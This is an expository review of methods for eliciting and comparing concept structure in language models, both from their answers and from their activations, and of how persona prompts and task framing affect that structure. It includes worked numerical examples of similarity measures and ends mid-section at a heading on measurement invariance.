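# Stability of concept structure in language models under changes of task framing and demographic persona

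## What concept structure is and why its stability is tested

Concept structure is the pattern of relations among a set of concepts, such as which are alike, which attributes go together, and which outcomes rank above others. Psychologists have long inferred people's concept structure from their judgments. Researchers now collect the same kinds of judgments from large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. Suppose a model rates how alike "dog", "wolf", "hammer" and "saw" are, one pair at a time, on a scale from 1 to 7. It gives dog and wolf a 6, hammer and saw a 5, and each of the four animal-tool pairs a 1 or a 2. The experimenter then tells the model to answer as a 70-year-old woman from Texas and collects the six ratings again.

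Some change would be reasonable. The woman might use the upper end of the scale more freely, or put dog and wolf further apart because dogs live in houses and wolves kill livestock. It would be strange if hammer ended up closer to dog than to saw, since nothing about age, sex or home state would explain it.

Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They gave models identities such as "Ms. Olson" and collected ratings for every pair among 67 object concepts. Eight people had rated the same pairs for an earlier study, and the correlation between any two people's ratings ranged from 0.363 to 0.654, so real respondents also disagree a good deal. Their disagreement is clearest on fine comparisons. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) uses questions such as whether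 a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and cites an average agreement of 50% between people on such judgments. A persona that stands for a particular person could therefore change the fine relations without changing the broad ones. This also makes dog, wolf, hammer and saw a poor test set, because most of their structure is the split between animals and tools, which almost any persona would preserve.

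Ratings can also change without any change in structure. Suppose the model rates how dangerous each of the four things is from 1 to 10, and gives dog 2, hammer 3, saw 5 and wolf 8. With a cautious persona, it gives 3, 4, 6 and 9. Every score rises by one, but the order of the concepts and the distances between them stay the same. With another persona, it gives dog 5, hammer 3, saw 2 and wolf 8. The average is still 4.5, but dog has risen from last place to second and saw has dropped from second to last. Comparing average scores would therefore detect an effect only for the cautious persona, while comparing structure would detect one only for the other persona.

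### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. At this point "dog" has the same vector wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text, and another operation transforms the result. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A similarity rating of "6" is one such token. The numbers that the model computes at each layer are called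 activations.

After a few layers, the vector at "dog" contains information from the words around it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, concluded from this that it is unclear whether any word in such a model has a meaning apart from its context. That is a fair description of single vectors, but it tells us less about the relations among them. If a change of prompt moves the vectors for all four concepts by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them stay the same.

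The order of the prompt also matters. In chat models, each position generally draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a persona instruction that comes after the word "dog" cannot affect the activations at "dog". It can affect only later positions, including the one where the model produces its rating. An experimenter who puts the persona last and measures activations at the concept words will therefore find perfect stability, regardless of how the persona affects later positions.

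Elicited structure is what experimenters reconstruct from a model's answers, such as the six similarity ratings. Internal structure is what they compute from its activations, for instance from the distances between the vectors at "dog", "wolf", "hammer" and "saw". Ogg and colleagues worked with ratings because answers are available for any model that people can query, whereas the developers of many leading models do not give outsiders access to activations.

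One kind of structure can change without the other. A persona instruction might leave the distances among the four vectors intact and alter only the later computation that turns them into a rating. Or the distances might shift by amounts too small to change a rating on a seven-point scale. An experimenter cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these happened.

### The semantic core in people

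Philosophers and psychologists usually reserve the word "concept" for something in a mind. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Researchers can run a stability test on a model without assuming it has conscious thoughts, because the test requires only that the model's answers or activations show some regular pattern across the things words name.

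The expectation that such a pattern should survive a change of task comes from research on people in the 1970s, above all by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. This research mainly concerned typicality, or how good an example of its category people consider something to be. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of everyday things. The items came from six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons, with 20 items in each. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the weights for each item. These sums correlated highly with typicality ratings from an earlier study, in which chair ranked highest among the furniture and telephone lowest. The students listing attributes were not asked to judge typicality, but their lists produced much the same gradient.

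Rosch's 1978 review, *Principles of Categorization*, reported that results from other tasks agreed. Typicality predicts how fast people confirm that a thing belongs to a category, which members they list first and which ones children learn early. Typicality ratings also remained stable when experimenters changed the instructions. Naming and sorting tasks similarly agreed on the level at which people categorize objects. Adults who saw a picture of a kitchen chair almost always called it a "chair", although they knew the words "furniture" and "kitchen chair", and children could group pictures by type at this middle level long before they generally sorted things by type. More recently, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgments about images and about language converge on one relational structure.

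Rosch warned against inferring a mechanism from these results. Typicality effects rule out some accounts of how the mind stores categories but are consistent with many others. One account that explains why tasks agree is a common semantic core, a single store of concepts that every task uses. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026), in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, place its hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobes, where information from the different senses comes together. Patients whose anterior temporal lobes gradually waste away lose concepts across tasks. For example, they may be unable to name an orange and also not know to peel it.

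On this account, other brain regions select the part of a concept that the task requires. A person asked to sort by shape will put a pear with a lightbulb rather than an orange, but will still know that the lightbulb isn't edible. A person's answers can therefore change a great deal while the core of the concept stays stable. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (Folstein and Dieciuc, 2019) describes a small neural network that illustrates this. In one layer, the similarities among concepts are the same in every context. In the next layer they depend on the task, so a penguin is close to other birds when the network has to name it and closer to fish when the network has to list what it can do. Someone who saw only the network's answers would measure an unstable structure and miss the stable one in the earlier layer.

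Researchers still dispute how far the human core is free of context. The brain-imaging study *Barking up the right tree* found that the same word produced different patterns of activity in the lower part of the anterior temporal lobe depending on which of its meanings was relevant. This is evidence against a core that holds one fixed pattern per word, but weaker evidence against one fixed pattern per concept, since the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog are arguably two concepts that share a spelling.

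Jackson and colleagues report simulations in which networks extracted concepts well and still answered selectively when they handled the task and the concepts in separate areas. A transformer has no such division built in, so the comparison with it is loose in this important respect. The instruction and the concept words pass through the same layers, and researchers have to test whether training separates their processing anyway.

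### Why stability needs a test

A claim that a model groups certain occupations with women, or ranks one outcome above another, is true of the model only if the pattern persists when the question is reworded. Persona prompts can easily disrupt such patterns. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared answers to multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, some demographic and some occupational, across experimental settings like those of earlier studies. All five models gave answers that were unstable to some degree, though the larger models were more stable. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The experiment also compared answers only individually. Relations among many answers can stay the same while individual answers change, as with the cautious persona above, so the result is a reason to test structure but does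 not predict the outcome of such a test. Stability also matters in practice because some researchers use persona-prompted models in place of human respondents, a method known as silicon sampling.

Another reason to test stability is that models learn from text by many kinds of authors, including veterinarians, carpenters, novelists and children. Clues about the author help a model predict the next word. A model that has learned to use these clues well may hold many arrangements of concepts and use whichever one fits the apparent author.

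Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, observed a similar effect in activations. Using yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, they found a direction in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 model that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then gave the model a scripted argument between two language models, one of which claimed to be conscious while the other denied it. On questions about consciousness, the answers on the "factual" side switched back and forth with the role the model was playing. In other role-play conversations, answers to general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly where they had been. Stories openly presented as fiction had much less effect. The experiment tracked only one direction, not a full set of relations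 among concepts, but it shows that a role can reorganize part of what a model represents while leaving other parts mostly unchanged.

Model size seems to have opposite effects in these two studies. *Persona Non Grata* finds less instability in larger models, while Lampinen and colleagues found strong shifts in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, weaker ones at 12 billion and little change at 4 billion. Both findings could be true, because a more capable model may be better at ignoring irrelevant details of a prompt and also better at taking up a role. However, the models and measures differ too much for the comparison to establish this.

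### One core, many characters or no core

Researchers have three competing expectations for the results of these tests. The first is that a model has a single core concept structure, as people are thought to. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with evidence from activations. The researchers had LLaMA3-70B infer words from descriptions ("Earth's natural satellite" for "moon") after varying numbers of worked examples, then compared the relations among the resulting vectors. The relations formed after one example correlated at 0.800 with those formed after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.970 after 24 examples. Xu and colleagues call the structure context-independent, but they varied only the examples in the context, not the task or the persona.

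On the many-characters view, each persona has its own concept structure, which should stay the same across tasks while the model remains in that role. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their findings as role play, though theories of personas differ on whether anything lies beneath the roles. The no-core view goes further and holds that the model works out how concepts relate anew for each prompt. Suresh and colleagues raised this possibility after finding that one model's structure was less consistent across three tasks than people's.

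| Expectation | New task, same persona | New persona, same task |
|---|---|---|
| One core | Internal structure holds; answers may vary with what the task selects | Internal structure holds; answers may vary in how they use it |
| Many characters | Structure holds | Structure changes |
| No core | Structure changes | Structure changes, as it may after any rewording |

An experiment that varies only the persona cannot distinguish a model with a separate concept structure for each persona from a model with no stable structure, because both possibilities predict change. An experiment that varies only the task cannot distinguish separate structures for each persona from one structure shared by all personas, because both predict stability across tasks. Mixed outcomes are also possible. For example, every persona might share a division into animals and tools while finer relations vary. If the only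 evidence is the model's answers, a stable structure from which each task selects different features can look the same as no stable structure.

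## Getting a concept structure out of a language model

Every procedure for eliciting concept structure starts with a fixed list of concepts and produces numbers that relate them, usually a dissimilarity matrix, which gives the distance between every pair of concepts. The procedures differ in what they ask the model, and some relations appear in the answers to some questions but not others.

### Listing properties and rating pairs

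In feature listing, the experimenter asks the model for the properties of each concept, then asks whether each concept has each property that came up. Suresh and colleagues used the prompt "List all the properties of" followed by the concept, then asked yes/no questions with one-word answers. The answers fill a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. For example, if the properties are "has fur", "is a pet", "has a handle" and "has metal parts", dog gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and wolf gets 1, 0, 0, 0. Dog and wolf differ in one column, while dog and hammer differ in all four. Hammer and saw have identical rows, so more properties are needed to distinguish them.

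The yes/no step is necessary because people's lists often omit obvious properties. People describing a tiger tend not to mention that it breathes or has DNA, although, as *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) points out, tigers share these properties with all other animals and plants. Tables verified by the language model FLAN-T5 explained people's similarity judgments about distantly related concepts better than the human lists did. However, verification requires many questions. For *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025), language models checked about 6.5 million concept-property pairs, or roughly 8,300 properties per concept. A stability test should use the same property list in every condition, because if each persona writes its own, the experimenter cannot separate a change in what the model mentions from a change in what it affirms.

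In pairwise rating, experimenters ask the model directly how similar two concepts are, for example on a scale from 1 to 7, instead of asking about their properties. A set of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 67 objects in Ogg and colleagues' experiment make 2,211 pairs, and 500 concepts would make 124,750. Subtracting each rating from 7 gives a distance. Experimenters should ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, since a model may rate "dog, wolf" differently from "wolf, dog". If they can see the probabilities of the possible answers, they can also take an average weighted by probability, so a model that puts 60% on "2" and 40% on "3" gets a rating of 2.4.

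*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) cites differences in how people use rating scales as a reason to compare three words at a time instead.

### Odd-one-out choices

In the triplet odd-one-out task, the model is given three concepts and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair, with the third concept as context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, which might be paired with milk when the third item is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. The similarity of two concepts is the probability that the model pairs them, averaged over many third items. In a common variant, the experimenter names one word as an anchor and asks which of two others is closer to it.

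Experimenters who ask for similarity judgments can define "similar" or leave it undefined. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people judged 190 objects by appearance, function or context, depending on the condition. If "similar" is left undefined, a model could use any of these criteria, and a persona might change which one it uses.

The number of possible triplets grows so quickly that experimenters usually collect only a small sample and fit a model to it. The standard method is the sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) of Zheng and colleagues. It gives each concept i a vector $x_i$ of numbers that are zero or greater, one for each dimension. The similarity of two concepts is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the two numbers on each dimension and add up the results. The probability of choosing i and j as the pair,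 leaving k as the odd one out, is

$$p(\{i,j\}\mid\{i,j,k\})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "tool". Dog and wolf are both (1.5, 0) and hammer is (0, 1.5). The dot product of dog and wolf is 2.25, and the dot product of either animal with hammer is 0, so the rule predicts that the model will pick hammer as the odd one out 83% of the time. If the animal values for dog and wolf were 2 instead of 1.5, the prediction would be 96%.

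The fitting program doesn't know the vectors or what the dimensions mean. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them to minimize

$$-\sum_{s}\log p(\text{pair chosen in triplet } s)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i,f}x_{if},\qquad x_{if}\ge 0$$

where $x_{if}$ is the weight of concept i on dimension f. The first term is small when the vectors give a high probability to the choices that the respondent actually made. The second term charges a price for every weight above zero, so a dimension survives only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself. Researchers set the price λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts triplets left out of the fit. Because no weight can be negative, two dimensions cannot cancel each other out, and people can usually tell what a dimension stands for by looking at the concepts that score highest on it. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection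 of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, the program started with 90 random dimensions and at the end dropped every dimension on which all weights were below 0.1.

Zheng and colleagues fitted a model to 1.45 million human choices about photographs of 1,854 objects, covering about 0.13% of the possible triplets. The resulting 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no method could have exceeded about 67.3% because people disagree. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) offers a related method for experimenters who have only pairwise similarities, or an incomplete set of them.

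### A large example: emotion in 2,180 videos

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, applied SPoSE to the judgments of two models about 2,180 short, emotionally evocative videos. Llama 3.1 made 5.5 million judgments from captions, and Qwen2-VL, which accepts video, made 7.1 million from the clips themselves. The researchers built the triplets by combining each of the 2,375,110 possible pairs of videos with three randomly chosen third videos, one per triplet. The full set covered only 0.41% of the possible triplets but included every pair at least three times.

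Du and colleagues prompted each model to act as an expert in analyzing the emotions conveyed in videos. The model first described its emotional response to each of three videos, then named the one that was noticeably different and explained why. Predictions stopped improving at about 30 dimensions, so they kept 30 for each model. Both models had a dimension for adoration, on which cute animals scored highest. Qwen2-VL had separate dimensions for romance and sexual desire, which Llama combined into one.

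Du and colleagues then checked the fit by running it ten times from different random starting points and matching each dimension to its closest counterpart in the other runs. The dimensions were highly reproducible. They also predicted new judgments, with the Qwen2-VL dimensions capturing 91.59% of the explainable variance in held-out choices. For a separate set of 66 videos, the similarities predicted from the dimensions correlated at up to 0.85 with those computed directly from the model's choices.

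These results show that 30 dimensions summarize the judgments well, but not that the models would make the same judgments if asked differently. The ten runs all used the same answers, and the held-out answers came from the same kind of prompt. Every judgment in the main data came from a model playing an emotion expert, so the structure might be specific to that role. To test this, researchers would have to collect the choices again with another role or none, then compare the two structures.

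### Questionnaires and preferences

Du and colleagues chose triplets partly because they think rating scales force experience into labels the experimenter picked in advance. Questionnaires have this limitation too, but they are convenient for traits and attitudes. The model rates its agreement with statements such as "I enjoy parties" and "I worry a lot", and the researcher computes how strongly the answers to each pair of items correlate.

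A correlation requires many respondents, and one model answering once counts as one respondent. Researchers can get more rows by sampling answers repeatedly, rewording the items or assigning personas, but these methods measure different things. Repeated sampling shows which answers vary together under one prompt, while a set of personas shows which answers vary together across a simulated population. To compare women with men, for example, researchers would need many simulated women and many simulated men, and a separate correlation table for each group. They should also include items worded in the opposite direction, because a model that agrees with everything makes all items look related.

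Forced choices between outcomes yield a preference order. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed the model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted answers. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that its value varies from one occasion to the next. The probability of preferring x to y is

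$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively so that they could ask fewer questions. They began with random pairs, fitted the utilities, and then asked about outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts, about a tenth of all pairs. It uses the model's answer probabilities instead of repeated samples and fixes every variance at 1, so the fit cannot show whether the model's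 answers are less consistent for one concept than for the others.

A fitted utility means little if it fails to predict new choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checked each ranking against comparisons left out of the fit, and all 28 rankings passed its threshold of 85% accuracy. Even a good fit gives only one number per outcome, and two outcomes with the same utility may have nothing else in common. Utilities are also measured relative to the noise in the choices, so a persona that makes the model more decisive can stretch all the differences between utilities without changing their order.

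### Reading structure from activations

Experimenters can get a vector for each concept from a model's activations without having the model answer questions, but they have to make many decisions about which activations to use. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 short stories for each of 23 emotions without naming the emotion. The researchers ran the stories through a small Llama model and recorded the residual stream at layer 21 of 32. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all token positions from the 50th onward, then over the 125 stories, and subtracted the mean of the 23 resulting vectors.

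The choice of layer can make a concept structure look stable. Before the first layer, the vectors don't yet depend on context, so no persona can change them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a model trained only to predict text. Much of the arrangement of 171 emotions was already present in the context-free vectors. The main exception was arousal, or how calm or excited an emotion is. A stable structure in an early layer may therefore reflect only the similarity of the words.

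Examining too few directions in a layer can also hide structure. Researchers often summarize a set of vectors by its first principal component, the direction along which the vectors differ most. In emotion studies, this component often matches valence, or how pleasant the emotion is. In one of the models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the match collapsed in later layers, although the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar. Someone who tracked only the first component would have concluded that the structure had disappeared. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that a regression combining several components recovered arousal with a correlation of 0.87. With only 27 emotions, though, such a regression can fit chance patterns, so researchers should test it on emotions left out of the fit.

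Researchers also have to choose a token position. For a single word, they usually take the last token, because only that one can draw on the whole word. The last position of the prompt also contains information about the task and the coming answer. If the question is "Is it dangerous?", wolf and saw may have similar representations there because the answer to both is yes.

Averaging over several templates or stories removes accidents of wording, but the choice of templates or stories still affects the result. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, stories written by a Gemma model raised the correlation with arousal from at most 0.21 to at least 0.43 in both models tested. Researchers should also average only within a condition, because averaging over the personas they want to compare removes the effect they are looking for.

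Mean-centring, or subtracting the average vector, can completely change the similarity between two concepts. Suppose dog is (10, 1) and hammer is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Centring each persona's vectors separately also removes any shift that all concepts share. But the average depends on which concepts are in the set, so the set must be the same in every condition.

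The experimenter can read the residual stream or the output of one component, such as a single attention head (one of several units that compute attention in a layer). Linhardt and colleagues found that the similarity structure changed gradually from layer to layer in the residual stream but fluctuated much more in the output of attention layers. A single head can isolate information that other signals obscure in the residual stream. But a model may have hundreds of heads, and some will match a hypothesis by chance, so researchers who select the best head or layer should test it on other concepts.

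Researchers can also analyze activations the same way they analyze answers. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this with an image-recognition network in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. For each of 20 million triplets, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations and counted the pair with the largest one as the network's choice. They then fitted dimensions to these choices as they did for people.

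### Where activations and answers disagree

*Cat, Rat, Meow* compares models' activations and answers with human judgments, using 2,539 triplets in which people had said which of two words was closer to an anchor. Linhardt and colleagues fed each word to the model on its own and recorded the activations of its last token in every layer. The activation-based choice was the word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. They also asked the models trained to follow instructions which word was closer. They scored both kinds of choice by how often each matched the human majority, which individual people matched 82% of the time.

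| Model | Activations, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The activations of the small models match people about as well as those of the larger ones, but the small models' answers are no better than guessing. Few of the answers were invalid, so formatting errors don't explain the gap. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than they can express in answers. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering scored higher on answers (0.80) than on activations (0.71), possibly because it could work out the relation in its written reasoning.

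The activation scores have a slight advantage because they come from whichever layer matched people best. With more than 2,500 triplets, this probably adds only a point or two, far less than the gap for the small models. Equal scores are harder to interpret because the study compared activations and answers with people's choices but not with each other. For Qwen-2.5-7B, each differed from the majority on 21% of triplets, so they could differ from each other on anything from none to 42%. The model also saw each word alone when its activations were recorded, but within a question when it answered. Most people matched "cat" with "meow", while the activations of all the models without instruction training favored "rat". Adding a question about meaning to the input might have changed that.

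### Common faults and their signs

A model has option-order bias when it picks one position too often. In Du and colleagues' early trials, Qwen2-VL favored the last video, even when the prompt told it to ignore position. The bias disappeared when they placed text between the videos instead of showing all three before the question. With two options, Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car came first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They therefore interpret "always A" as indifference, and treating it as a 50–50 preference improved predictions of other choices. This works less well if a persona makes the model answer "A" to nearly everything, because averaging then leaves almost no structure to compare. Researchers should report how often the model chose each position for each persona.

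Refusals and invalid answers distort the results most when they are uneven. If a model refuses to compare certain groups of people under only one persona, that persona's matrix has gaps where a difference might be. Filling the gaps with the midpoint of the scale would make those groups look equally similar to everything. Strict formats can also make a model look incapable. Most models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* scored around zero when the prompt did not ask for a one-word answer, because the scoring program rejected full-sentence answers. Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" avoids this formatting problem but can conceal a refusal. If the two together have a probability of 2%, rescaling them to 100% turns an answer the model would almost never give into an apparent preference.

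Ratings crowded at one end of the scale produce many ties. If a model rates every animal-tool pair 1, its ratings don't show whether a wolf is more like a saw or a hammer, and a persona that moves all ratings toward 7 can erase distinctions among the animals. Counting how often each number occurs reveals the problem. Triplets avoid ties because the model has to choose even when all three concepts are very different.

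Too few triplets leave the fit with little to learn from. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, found that SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing with 5% of the training data for the 1,854 objects. With 10%, results varied widely between random starting points. Their own method, which estimates the uncertainty of each weight, did much better on both. They also derived a number of triplets that is enough for either method. With their suggested settings, m concepts and d dimensions require

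$$n \ge 50\,(m\,d\,\ln 5+\ln 1000)$$

For 2,180 videos and 30 dimensions, the formula gives 5.3 million triplets, close to the 5.5 million that Du and colleagues collected from Llama. The formula is cautious. It gives 7.3 million for 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, but Zheng and colleagues got a good fit with a fifth of that number. For small sets, it can give more triplets than exist. Sixty-seven concepts form only 47,905 triplets, so an experimenter can ask about all of the triplets under each persona.

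## Measuring whether two structures match

Experimenters usually compare the dissimilarity matrices from two conditions by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances in one matrix with the distances in the other. The matrices only have to cover the same concepts, so RSA can compare two matrices built from ratings, two built from activations, or one of each. Several other measures are also in use, and they respond to different kinds of change, so a structure can be stable by one measure and unstable by another.

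### A worked example

Suppose a model rates the similarity of dog, wolf, hammer and saw on a scale from 1 to 10, first without a persona and then with one.

| Pair | No persona | Rank | Persona | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| hammer–saw | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| wolf–saw | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| wolf–hammer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| dog–hammer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
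| dog–saw | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

RSA normally uses the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. For n pairs without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference in rank. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Converting the similarities to distances would reverse both rankings and give the same result.

The Spearman correlation of 0.71 is fairly high mostly because both sets of ratings separate animals from tools, ranking dog–wolf and hammer–saw above the four animal–tool pairs. Among those four pairs, the squared rank differences add up to 8, and ρ is only 0.20. Subtracting 1 from every persona rating changes neither correlation, because the ranks stay the same. The Pearson correlation over all six pairs is higher, at 0.89, because it uses the ratings themselves and so gives more weight to the large gap between the top two ratings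 and the rest.

Experiments with more concepts show similar differences between parts of a matrix. The ratings that Ogg and colleagues collected from GPT-5-mini correlated with the average human ratings at 0.776 over all pairs, 0.859 for pairs within a category (such as cow and goat), and 0.626 for pairs from different categories. For example, people rated eyes and ears as related to most animals, but the models mostly did not.

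Combining different kinds of pairs in one correlation can also hide a match. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared how a model's activations arrange demographic groups with how those groups answer surveys. The correlation was about 0.17 across all the groups, but about 0.50 among those defined by age and party and also among those defined by education and income. Experimenters should therefore report a separate correlation for each block of the matrix that matters to their claim.

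### What each measure leaves out

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, so stretching or squaring all the distances does not change it, as *Geometric Stability* (2026) shows in a short proof. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) prefers it to Pearson for judgments from different sources because it does not depend on the scale. Pearson correlation is also unaffected if one respondent uses a wider range evenly, so Spearman's advantage is in handling uneven use, such as when a persona squeezes all the low ratings together. However, a persona could halve the gap between animals and tools and still get a Spearman correlation of 1.

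RSA on activations also does not detect rotation. If a persona rotates all the concept vectors together around the origin, the distances between them stay the same. A probe (a simple model trained to read a property from activations) could then fail under the persona even though RSA shows perfect stability.

The squared Procrustes correlation, which Suresh and colleagues used, compares positions instead of distances. They first reduced each set of distances to a map of the concepts in three dimensions. The Procrustes method then shifts, turns, flips and resizes one map to bring it as close as possible to the other. If X and Y hold the two sets of coordinates, each centred on zero and scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the result is

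$$r^2_{\text{Proc}}=1-\min_{s,Q}\lVert X-sYQ\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_k\sigma_k\Big)^2$$

where s resizes the map, Q rotates or flips it, and the σ's are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. The result is the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, so a stable structure is one in which the concepts keep the same overall shape.

Large distances dominate the squared Procrustes correlation. Suppose dog is at (−5, 1), wolf at (−5, −1), hammer at (5, 1) and saw at (5, −1), and a persona swaps hammer and saw. Each animal is now closer to the tool that was farther away. The squared Procrustes correlation is still 0.92, while the Spearman correlation of the distances is 0.50.

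For questionnaires, researchers often assume that a few underlying traits, called factors, explain why some answers go together. An item's loading measures how strongly the answer depends on a factor. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings a and b of the same items in two conditions:

$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Halving all the loadings in one condition leaves φ unchanged, so "stable" means that the items contribute to the factor in the same proportions. Unlike a correlation, φ does not subtract the average loading first, so it can be high just because all the loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 in one condition and the reverse order in the other give a φ of 0.69, although their Pearson correlation is −1.

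Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found this problem in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had 37 language models answer Lithuanian workplace questionnaires in the role of real employees and compared the resulting factors with those of the human sample. On a work engagement scale, φ averaged 0.859, but shuffling the items still gave 0.764, and 10 of the models did no better than chance. On a work performance scale, φ averaged only 0.828, but chance gave 0.365, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat it. Comparison with people also helps interpret φ. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), φ was 0.82 for the median generative language model and 0.97 for the real answers of the same 100 people.

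Researchers can also compare the correlations among questionnaire items directly. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compares matrices of correlations among six personality traits in three ways: it correlates the 15 entries of one matrix with those of the other, takes the square root of the summed squared differences, and counts the entries that have the same sign. If a persona strengthened every correlation by the same amount, the second measure would detect it but the first would not. Such strengthening is common in simulated respondents. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median generative model and 0.25 for the 100 people.

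Adding up differences treats a change from 0.10 to 0.20 as equal to one from 0.85 to 0.95. Correlations also constrain one another. If A correlates at 0.9 with B, and B at 0.9 with C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. For these reasons some researchers treat correlation matrices as points on a curved space, as Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, does with a model's questionnaire answers. One such distance is

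$$d(C_1,C_2)=\min_{D}\left\lVert\log\!\left(C_1^{-1/2}\,D\,C_2\,D\,C_1^{-1/2}\right)\right\rVert_F$$

where log is the matrix logarithm and D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that can give each item any spread. For two items this reduces to √2 times the difference in arctanh(r), as Kuketayev (2026), in *Connecting Riemannian Geometry and Statistical Inference for Correlation Matrices*, explains. The change from 0.10 to 0.20 then has a length of 0.14 and the change from 0.85 to 0.95 a length of 0.81.

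The distance doesn't depend on each item's average or spread, but rotating the matrix changes it because rotation mixes the items together. Computing it also requires more respondents than items. Kuketayev shows that with n normally distributed answers per condition and p items, n times the squared distance averages about 2p(p − 1) in large samples, even if the true correlations are identical. With ten items and 100 respondents per condition, noise alone would therefore give a distance of about 1.3.

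| Measure | Changes it misses | What "stable" means |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Spearman correlation | Anything that keeps the pairs in order, including rotation | The same pairs are the most and least alike |
| Squared Procrustes correlation | Shift, rotation, reflection and overall size | The concepts form the same shape |
| Factor congruence | Overall strength of the loadings | Items contribute to a factor in the same proportions |
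| Curved-space distance | Each item's average and spread | All correlations are nearly the same |

### Measurement invariance

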